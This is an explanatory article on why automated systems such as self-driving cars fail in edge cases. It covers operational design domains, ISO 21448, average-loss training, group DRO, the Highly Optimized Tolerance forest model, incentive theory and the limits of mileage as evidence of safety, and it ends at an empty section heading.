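# Safety failures of systems optimised for ideal conditions and untested edge cases

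## What an edge case is, and how a system comes to be unprepared for it

Engineers design an automated system for a particular set of circumstances, run most of their tests in those circumstances and, if the system learns from data, gather the data there too. Many systems then work well in those circumstances but fail, sometimes fatally, in conditions that were rare, unforeseen, or known to the developers but left out. This has happened with cars, aircraft, rockets and medical software, and more recently with language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools (files, browsers, code) over many steps. Much of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, where standards bodies and regulators have had to describe the problem in writing.

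### The conditions a system is built for

Nominal conditions are the usual circumstances for which developers design, train and test a system. For a car, they might be a dry road, daylight and traffic that keeps to its lanes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, sets separate performance requirements for nominal traffic, for critical traffic that calls for emergency operation, for the boundaries of the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, and for failures.

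Those boundaries belong to the operational design domain, the developer's stated limits on where, when and in what conditions a system may operate. A robotaxi company might allow its cars only on certain streets of one city, below a certain speed and never in snow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) includes the state of the vehicle among the conditions, for example the capability of its sensors. It also notes that "designed" here means "specified", so a car may not have encountered everything its domain allows in training or testing.

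Most systems that perceive a road rely on machine learning. Developers collect examples, label them (this is a pedestrian, this is a sign) and adjust a model to reduce its average error over those examples, called the average loss. The examples are the training data, and they reflect the conditions in which they were collected. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay by Phil Koopman that draws on about thirty years of work on self-driving cars, gives the simple example of a company that gathers all its driving data on sunny days. In rain, the camera images look different and the car responds differently to its controls, so we should expect the system to struggle. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

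More data may solve the problem for rain, but it helps less with what engineers call the long tail (or heavy tail), a very large number of situations that are each rare but together occur often enough to matter. Koopman compares collecting driving data to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample will almost certainly not contain a grand-prize winner, and anyone who learned the payoffs from it would miss the outcome that matters most. Severe crashes are the same kind of event, except that they are losses. A mattress on the motorway, a horse in a tunnel and a traffic light on the back of a lorry may each be absent from a company's data, yet a large fleet will keep encountering situations like these.

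### What people mean by "edge case"

Engineers, journalists and company spokespeople all call such situations edge cases, but mean different things by the term. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French paper on safety testing, observes that "edge" can refer to the limits of the field of use, to extreme severity or to very low probability. A situation can be an edge case in one sense but not another. For example, a car at the top of its permitted speed range is at a limit of its field of use, but driving at that speed is not improbable.

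The oldest sense of "edge case" comes from software testing, where it means a value at the extreme of its range or at the boundary between two behaviours. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, similarly defines it as a single parameter value that is rare but plausible. A rare combination of two or more values is a "corner case". An early version of the entry, BSI's *Corner case* (2020), added that each value might be within the system's capabilities on its own.

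In the driverless-car industry, "edge case" usually means a rare or surprising event. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, likes to use the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball down the street (Tech Brew, 2026). *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines the term more carefully, as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" is relative to a fleet, so the situation happens often enough to cause trouble in full deployment but is not captured in the design or the requirements. Under this definition, a situation stops being an edge case once engineers identify and handle it.

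Koopman has since stopped defining edge cases by rarity. He now defines an edge case as a situation that is under-represented in the training data or missing from it, however common it is in the world. People wearing shorts in winter are an edge case if the company collected its data somewhere else, in weather suited to summer clothing. Construction workers' high-visibility vests are an edge case if the test drivers always avoided construction zones. A practical reason for the change is that companies use "edge case" to dismiss an embarrassing incident as a freak event, which doesn't convince a bystander who sees the same thing every week.

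*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines much the same idea mathematically, under the name "corner case". Let P be the distribution of a model's training examples, each consisting of an observation x (say, a camera image) and its correct label y. A new example is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. The paper distinguishes a new object in an otherwise familiar scene from a change that affects the whole image, such as fog. Its best argument for defining corner cases by the training data rather than by lists of strange events is the example of a traffic jam. One earlier paper had classified a jam as an anomaly, but the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell for use with a driver on standby operate only in traffic jams, so for them an open road is the unusual case.

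The data-based sense is the most useful one for safety, but it needs a small extension to cover systems that don't learn from data. For example, the designers of a rocket's guidance software can leave a situation out of their calculations or tests. An edge case is therefore a situation that is missing from or under-represented in a system's design, training data or tests, whether or not people find it unusual. A system will not necessarily fail in an edge case. Some models work well on inputs unlike anything in their training data, but it takes a test or an accident to find out which models do.

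### Dry roads, wet roads and a stop sign

Koopman uses a simplified chart to show how gaps in data arise. Each point on the chart is one moment of driving. The training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days, and the system should handle any new point that falls inside a cluster. Point A falls between the clusters and might be a road after the rain has stopped, damp but without puddles. With no examples of damp roads, the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response could be something in between. Point B, which might be a frozen or flooded road, lies so far outside both clusters that the data give no basis for any response.

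The two points call for somewhat different work. More examples from ordinary days might fill the gap around A, whereas B requires data from icy roads. The picture also understates the problem, since a real system can be far from its data in many more than two dimensions. Nor does the picture easily fit a third case that Koopman mentions, a dry road made slippery by oil spilled from a lorry. Such a road is part of the world the training data should represent, but it is too rare to have got into the sample, and a system that judges by the look of the surface could place it in the middle of the dry cluster.

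A scene can be new to a self-driving car even when every object in it is familiar. Any good set of training data will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The objects are the same in both scenes, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A bright vest or visible roadworks may help the car tell the difference, but the worker may not be wearing a vest and the roadworks may be round the corner. Similar problems arise around schools, where the stop sign on the side of a bus counts only when it is extended, and a child may have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

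A checklist of objects, however long, cannot show whether a system is ready, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry has tried to turn these ideas into a procedure. Its older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor or a crashed program. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though every component works as built. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Under the standard, such an event occurs when something in the scene, called the triggering condition, activates an insufficiency in the system's specification or technical performance.

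The standard then sorts all the scenarios a vehicle might meet by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Area 2: assess the risk, change the system or restrict its use, then test the known scenarios | Area 3: search for such scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low |
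| Not hazardous | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 4: keep or enlarge |

Most of the work concerns the hazardous scenarios in the top row. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and reduce it to an acceptable level by modifying the function. They may improve a sensor or forbid the system to operate in the conditions concerned. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must argue from statistics, and the recommended methods include long drives with test fleets and the systematic or random variation of scenarios. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian-braking system, explains that once a search finds such a scenario, it becomes known and the developer treats it accordingly. For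 the bottom row, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the general aim as maximising or maintaining the safe areas.

Developers must define "acceptable" with a number. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's example for the emergency brake. The brake must not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find the human figure, the developer divides the total distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year, and may then add a safety factor.

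The areas on the chart represent the number of scenarios, not the risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. A developer could shrink Area 3 by discovering a thousand hazards that almost never occur, and the risk would hardly change. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard provides no way to measure the hazardous set. The standard instead suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the deeper concern that the whole procedure assumes developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before deployment. That is a large assumption if the tail is as long as Koopman thinks. The 2022 edition partly addresses this problem with a new clause that requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field after release and reconsider the risk when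 a new hazard appears. ISO began work on a draft of the next edition in July 2026.

### Three ways to be unprepared

"Unknown" in the standard means unknown to the developer, not absent from the data. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training data as an example of unknown hazards and inputs outside the operational design domain as an example of known ones. Damp roads do not fit this pairing, because they can be missing from the data even though every engineer knows about them and most operational design domains would permit them. It is therefore better to ask how the system came to be unprepared.

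Sometimes a system is unprepared for a condition because nobody thought of it. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters, and a designer who has never visited one would be unlikely to include such a sign in a specification. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it. Only a search or an incident will reveal such a condition.

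In other cases, developers know about a condition but leave it out. This can be sound, as when a company whose cars cannot yet drive in snow keeps them off snowy roads. But the restriction protects people only if something enforces it. A driver may switch on the automation where the manufacturer has prohibited it, and ISO requires developers to consider such misuse when it is reasonably foreseeable. Developers also postpone preparing for some conditions. Driverless fleets depend on remote assistance staff, who advise a vehicle when its software cannot determine what to do, and a power cut can leave many vehicles needing help at once. Koopman urges companies to plan for that, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before they experience one.

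Even when the data covered the condition, the model may have learned the wrong thing from it. Machine learning finds whatever features predict the label, and these may include shortcuts, which give the right answer in the training data but not in general. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, and the yellow objects in it were road signs. Because that shortcut came from a gap in the data, adding examples of yellow raincoats might remove it. But Koopman notes that extra examples do not always help, citing the robotaxis that a school district tried to help train to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning is to blame, because when one model handles everything from the camera image to the steering, engineers struggle to work out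 which data would correct a mistake.

Definitions of edge cases based on training data run into difficulty here. For Schmidt and colleagues, a condition ceases to be a corner case once examples of it enter the training data. That is true by definition, but the model may still mishandle the condition. Koopman holds that any mistake without an equipment defect shows, by definition, that the system was under-trained on the situation. This makes every such error an edge case and hides a difference that matters for repair. A developer who lacks examples needs to collect them, while one who has plenty and still sees the error may need to change the model or restrict where it operates. From outside, the yellow-clothing system's errors would look the same whether nobody on the project thought of raincoats or the team collected its data in good weather because that was easier. Only the developer's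 records could show which happened.

### Why kinds of evidence can disagree

Evidence about these failures comes from theory, developers' own accounts, controlled experiments, simulation, accident investigations, and the records and statistics of systems in service. Betschinske and colleagues separate the risk a system poses in a single scenario from the average risk it poses to society, and much of the apparent disagreement between sources reflects this difference. A stress test, which uses conditions chosen to be hard or unusual, can show that a car fails whenever it meets a certain arrangement of signs. Crash statistics for the same car can still be excellent, because it seldom meets that arrangement. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) warns that averages over a fixed set of test examples can also hide local failures. The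 evidence is selective too. An accident investigator starts from a case that went wrong and may never learn how often the same situation passed safely, and a developer decides which of its own failures to describe.

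## Why optimising for the usual case leaves rare cases unprotected

Theory can explain why capable developers might neglect rare conditions without meaning to, but not how often they do. The simplest explanation is arithmetic and starts from average loss, which ordinary training reduces.

### What average loss rewards

Suppose a model meets several kinds of condition. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the share of training examples that come from each, and L₁, L₂ and so on the model's average error on them. The average loss is

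L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

so each condition counts in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. Take a model that meets only two. Usual conditions make up 99.9% of cases, and the model gets 1% of them wrong. Rare conditions make up 0.1%, and the model gets 50% of them wrong. In a million cases it makes 9,990 errors in usual conditions and 500 in rare ones, an average error of 1.049%. Now suppose the engineers have time for only one of two improvements.

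| Improvement | Errors avoided per million cases | New average error | Harm avoided if each rare error counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the usual error from 1% to 0.97% | about 300 | 1.019% | about 300 |
| Cut the rare error from 50% to 25% | 250 | 1.024% | 25,000 |

The first improvement reduces average loss more, though hardly any user would notice it. The second is better once a rare error counts as more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a usual one, so a weight of 100 is far more than enough here. But if the rare conditions were a hundred times rarer, halving their error would avoid only 2.5 errors per million cases. With a weight of 100, these would count as 250, against about 300 for the first improvement. The situations in a long tail differ enormously in frequency, so no single weight suits them all.

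The shares may also be accidents of data collection. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes this point about medical models for patients who have had different combinations of tests. The share of each combination reflects how often doctors ordered it when the data were collected, and clinical practice may change.

### Why a larger weight may not work

The obvious remedy is to multiply the loss on rare examples during training, but the effect of this weighting can fade as training continues. In one experiment in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted errors on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weighting changed the networks' decisions early in training. After a thousand passes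 through the data, networks trained with very different loss weights labelled similar proportions of new images as dogs.

The likely reason is that a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. The arithmetic above assumed that the model had to make errors somewhere, so a gain in one condition meant a loss in another. A network that makes no errors in training faces no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, but they had no principled way to choose its strength. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

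Rare examples also give a noisy learning signal. At each training step, the program uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. If rare conditions make up 0.1% of the data, a batch of 100 examples contains none of them about nine times in ten. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse an extreme case in which only critical events contribute, on average, to the gradient for safety. If critical events make up a share ρ of the data, an estimate that uses all the data is right on average, but its variance is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that uses only the critical events. If one moment in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. To get the 1/ρ figure, they also assume that the squared size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the event is critical, which they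 think is reasonable mainly at the start of training.

Liu and Feng's analysis suggests training only on critical events. They warn that crashes are not enough for this, because the model also needs near misses, in which the car's actions avoided a crash. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) provides some experimental support. In a driving simulator, choosing training data by how critical it was sharply reduced collisions and departures from the road, compared with uniform sampling. This works only if the data includes critical scenes.

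### Training for the worst-off group

A more radical remedy is to stop minimising the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and train the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. If θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for its loss on one example, ordinary training and group DRO solve different problems:

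- ordinary training: choose θ to minimise the average of ℓ over all examples
- group DRO: choose θ to minimise max over g of (the average of ℓ over group g)

The second problem amounts to preparing for the worst mixture of the groups, because that mixture consists entirely of the worst group. In the worked example, the quantity to minimise would be the 50% error in rare conditions, which would not change if the usual error were cut to 0.97%. During training, the algorithm raises the weight of any group with a high current loss, so the weights shift as the model improves.

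In one test, a model had to sort photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average while labelling every man as dark-haired.

| Training method | Average accuracy on new photographs | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
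| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO did not improve results, for much the same reason that the effect of weights fades. Both models had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, including those of blond men, and their failures appeared only on new ones. A penalty a thousand times the usual strength stopped the networks from fitting every training photograph, and the choice of objective then made a large difference.

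Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group by 49 percentage points but lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points. If 10,000 new photographs had the same mix as the training data, about 85 would show blond men, the worst group. Group DRO would make about 40 fewer errors on them and about 270 more on everyone else. The trade-off is therefore worthwhile only if an error on a blond man is more than about six times as bad as an error on anyone else. That would be hard to argue for hair colour, but a developer might well argue it for pedestrians whom a car tends to miss.

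Fixed weights sometimes do nearly as well as group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings of each method, weighting groups by the inverse of their size gave 83.3% accuracy on the worst group of photographs, against 88.9% for group DRO, with the same average accuracy. On a language task, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, fixed weights reached only 64.8% on the worst group, below both ordinary training at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%. The researchers suspect that the fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

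The method has a more basic limit, since someone must label the group of every training example. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any population with at least two groups contains a group whose omission has one of two results. Either the ordinary model is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some optimal solution for those groups has a higher expected loss on the omitted group than ordinary training would give. The proof doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers, but developers often can't know the relevant groups in advance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the groups that mattered to doctors changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment.

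Experimental results are mixed on how much an imperfect list of groups matters. In supplementary tests by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO kept its advantage when the groups were imperfectly specified. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which bird species a minority group contained between training and testing, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. In the widest comparison, *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. The methods helped with only some kinds of change in the mix of groups, and improving worst-group accuracy worsened other important measures.

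Developers can look for neglected groups without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that takes an ordinary model, finds held-out examples where the model gave the correct answer a low probability, and corrects the model along the directions those examples share. This raised the worst group's accuracy by 6.1 points from 72.1% on intensive-care records, and by 0.9 points from 93.3% on records of heart patients. But the method can only find failures that occur in the held-out data. If a company's recordings contain no horses in tunnels, there is no loss for that case, and methods that reweight losses cannot give it more weight.

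### A forest planted for the expected fires

Systems that learn nothing from data can have the same weakness, because designers put protection where they expect trouble. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, study this with a toy forest, using an idea they introduced in 1999. The forest is a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands somewhere. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is

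Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

where ρ is here the share of cells with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns. Planting more trees raises ρ, but it also joins the trees into larger patches that burn together. The planter can divide the patches with firebreaks, which are lines of empty cells, but each firebreak costs trees.

The planter knows, perhaps from past fires, where sparks tend to land, so the best plan puts many firebreaks around those places and few elsewhere. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) gives the exact rule for a version of the model. In two dimensions, the best size for a patch is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local probability of a spark. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the patches are a hundred times larger. The expected loss per unit of land there is still only a tenth as high, so a planter who judges by average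 loss has reason to leave that land less protected.

Such a forest does very well in the conditions it was planned for. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, Carlson and Doyle obtained yields above 0.9, and fires were much smaller on average than in a randomly planted forest. But if sparks land evenly across the grid instead, a patch's chance of burning is proportional to its size, so the large unprotected patches become the most likely to burn. A single stray tree in a firebreak also lets fire spread to the next patch. A randomly planted forest isn't sensitive to either change, but its yield is lower.

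Carlson and Doyle say the model is "emphatically not" meant to represent any specific system, and critics have found several faults in it. One concerns their claim that optimisation explains power laws, distributions in which very large losses are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Newman and colleagues calculate that the number of fires above a given size should fall with a slope of −3/2 on a logarithmic plot, but the slope for real forest fires is about −1/2. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the power law in a generalised version of the model follows from other power laws that Carlson and Doyle had to assume. These objections weaken the model as an account of fire statistics, but they don't affect the argument about where firebreaks go. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) notes that it is hard to imagine one designer optimising a whole complex system,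 and extends the model to many designers with separate interests.

A more important criticism for safety is that the planter in the model considers only average yield. Newman and colleagues replaced this planter with a risk-averse one, who gives each further loss more weight than the last. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and fires that destroyed everything no longer occurred. The huge fires therefore came from optimising the average, not from optimisation itself, and avoiding them in this model reduces the yield very little. However, Newman and colleagues say that the reduction could be larger in other models, and they only conjecture that the risk-averse planter's forest would also do better if the pattern of sparks changed.

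### Effort moves to what is measured

The planter in the forest both decides what matters and does the work. In a company, managers usually decide what matters and engineers do the work, and the managers have to judge the engineers by what can be measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economics source on the consequences. It begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

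In their model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The C terms describe how the worker's costs rise with effort. If C₁₂ is positive, effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, as when both must fit into the same working day. The employer should then pay a smaller bonus for the measured task, and reduce it further the more valuable the unmeasured task is.

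The bonus can even fall to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. Suppose both draw on the same pool of effort and the job is worthless without attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their effort into it, so the client does best to pay a fixed fee. This result holds only if contractors will willingly do some work without a bonus. If the two tasks instead help each other (C₁₂ is negative), a bonus for the measured task also draws effort into the other.

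The cited evidence is about how firms organise and pay people. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit bonus. This evidence fits the theory, but other explanations are possible and none of it concerns safety.

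Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can be extended to the testing of automated systems, though they did not do this themselves. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the model to AI, but it treats the AI system as the worker and its designer as the employer. Here the workers are engineers. Their measured task is improving a headline figure, such as an average benchmark score, and their unmeasured task is preparing for conditions outside the tests. Because both tasks need the same engineers' time, the model predicts that strong rewards for the headline figure will draw effort away from preparing for untested conditions, even if everyone in the company wants the system to be safe.

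Driving research provides a plausible example of such a figure. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports that public benchmarks for systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions "primarily feature nominal scenarios". When the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving for difficult, unusual scenes, automatic filters picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about a third of those. A popular score, average distance error, measures how far the planned path is from the one the driver took. In an emergency there may be several good paths, so a sensible swerve can score badly. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks are saturated, which makes it difficult to tell planners apart and may hide failures in rare scenes. It also finds that in such scenes human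 preferences disagree with both average distance error and the score based on expert ratings that Waymo proposed to replace it.

A poor benchmark does not show that any company pays its engineers to neglect rare conditions. Engineers also have consciences and fear lawsuits, and some tools, such as a better simulator, may help with both tasks. Crashes do eventually provide a measure of the neglected work, but serious ones are so rare that a year without one may be mostly luck, which in the formula is a very large σ². Developers can also widen what they measure, as Waymo did by publishing a benchmark of unusual scenes. As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer might have a separate team search for untested conditions, with pay that does not depend on the headline figure.

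### When neglecting a rare case is defensible

Protecting against rare cases also has drawbacks. Liu and Feng note that missing a dangerous situation could be fatal, but that too many false alarms would make a self-driving car too cautious. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 100,000 moments of driving, and a detector notices 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other moments. In ten million moments, it will detect 99 of the 100 hazards and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A car that brakes at every alarm will brake needlessly about a hundred times for each real hazard, and each time the car behind may run into it.

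If p is the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm of ignoring a real hazard and F the harm of braking for nothing, the car should brake when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

With the numbers above, braking is worthwhile only if ignoring a real hazard is more than about a hundred times as harmful as braking for nothing. That is surely true for a child in the road, but not for a plastic bag. A developer who suppresses some braking to avoid false alarms is betting that the detector has usually found something like the bag.

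Training for rare cases involves a similar trade-off. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) trained a driving model only on the examples with the largest losses in each batch. The resulting system was safer in rare events but performed worse in common ones. Sagawa and colleagues warn that guarding against a very broad set of possible conditions can produce "overly pessimistic" models, optimised for implausible situations.

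So it can be reasonable to leave a rare case unprotected. The argument for doing so is strongest when the developer knows about the condition, has roughly estimated its frequency and harm, and has found that the protection would do more harm than it prevents. The argument is much weaker if the loss would be catastrophic or if protection requires little sacrifice, as it did for the risk-averse planter. The developer should also have considered a better sensor, which could reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, or a narrower operational design domain.

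The argument does not justify neglecting a condition by accident. A model trained to minimise average loss may ignore a condition simply because it seldom appeared in the data, even though nobody compared H with F. Even when someone has made the comparison, the benefits and risks may fall on different people. Passengers get a smoother ride from fewer false alarms, while pedestrians bear much of the risk from a missed hazard.

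## What mileage and test counts can prove about rare failures

Weighing a rare failure against the drawbacks of preventing it requires knowing roughly how often it happens. The most direct evidence is a count of miles driven or tests passed, which reveals a lot about common failures but much less about rare ones.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

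(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After n clean miles, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the car is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the car beforehand. The rule applies to any series of independent trials. For example, a language-model agent that completes 300 test tasks without a dangerous mistake may still make one in every hundred tasks.

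*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

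Current death rates give similar answers. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a press release from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.19 for 2024 and an early estimate of 1.10 for 2025. These would require about 252 million and 272 million clean miles. FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million. First-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates, as older figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* show, so the 2026 figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

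A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive if it has some failures. All distances below are for 95% confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', from a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
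| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Mileage can therefore settle questions about crashes long before it settles questions about deaths.

Derek Jones, a software engineer, has asked why Kalra and Paddock's fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in about 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, which would already have been decided by the time a company had 100,000 driverless cars on the road. Strigini compares this with airliners. Most types have turned out to be safe, but regulators have to decide beforehand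 whether a new type will be an exception.

Strigini and Bev Littlewood had made a similar argument in 1993 about aircraft software claimed to have a probability of an accident below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim would take three billion hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In a 10,000-hour test, software a thousand times more dangerous than claimed would still have a 99% chance of a clean record, so the test should hardly change anyone's opinion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that operation before certification added almost nothing to what one could already claim, and that the other evidence did not make claims this strong plausible either. In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also argued that testing could not feasibly establish such low failure rates.

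### Two lists of hazards

Developers also fix the failures they count, so a million miles of driving might make a car much safer even if it proves little about deaths. How much safer it becomes depends on how the failures are distributed.

A car could have the same failure rate, one per 10,000 miles, in two cities with very different hazards. In the first city, it mishandles 10 hazards, each of which it meets once per 100,000 miles on average. In the second, it mishandles 100,000 hazards, each of which it meets once per billion miles on average. If the company drives a million miles in each city and permanently fixes the car's handling of each hazard the first time it appears, the chance that a particular hazard has not yet appeared is about 0.005% (e⁻¹⁰) in the first city and 99.9% (e^(−0.001)) in the second.

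| | Short list: 10 hazards | Long list: 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at the start | one per 10,000 miles | one per 10,000 miles |
| Chance that a given hazard has not appeared after a million miles | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Hazards left | almost certainly none | about 99,900 |
| Failure rate afterwards | close to zero | one per 10,010 miles |

The company makes about 100 repairs in the second city, compared with 10 in the first, yet the car is hardly any safer. Removing half the hazards on the long list would take nearly 700 million miles of driving.

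Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail safety ceiling. Real roads presumably contain both kinds of hazard, so a company would make fast progress and then stall. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) illustrates this with a 90/10 rule, in which the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems. Fixing all of those cases would cut the company's failure rate tenfold, say from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000. Driving more miles would then achieve little, because the remaining problems come from a huge number of rare cases.

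Extrapolating from the early progress would therefore be a mistake. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety decisions on one popular trend, the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over from the software, although they think it is useful for planning. Koopman suggests also measuring how often new kinds of surprise appear. If a fleet drives a million miles without one, driving has become an inefficient way to find more, but many may remain. By the 3/n rule, new surprises could still appear at a rate of up to three per million miles.

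### Counting the hazards that appeared once

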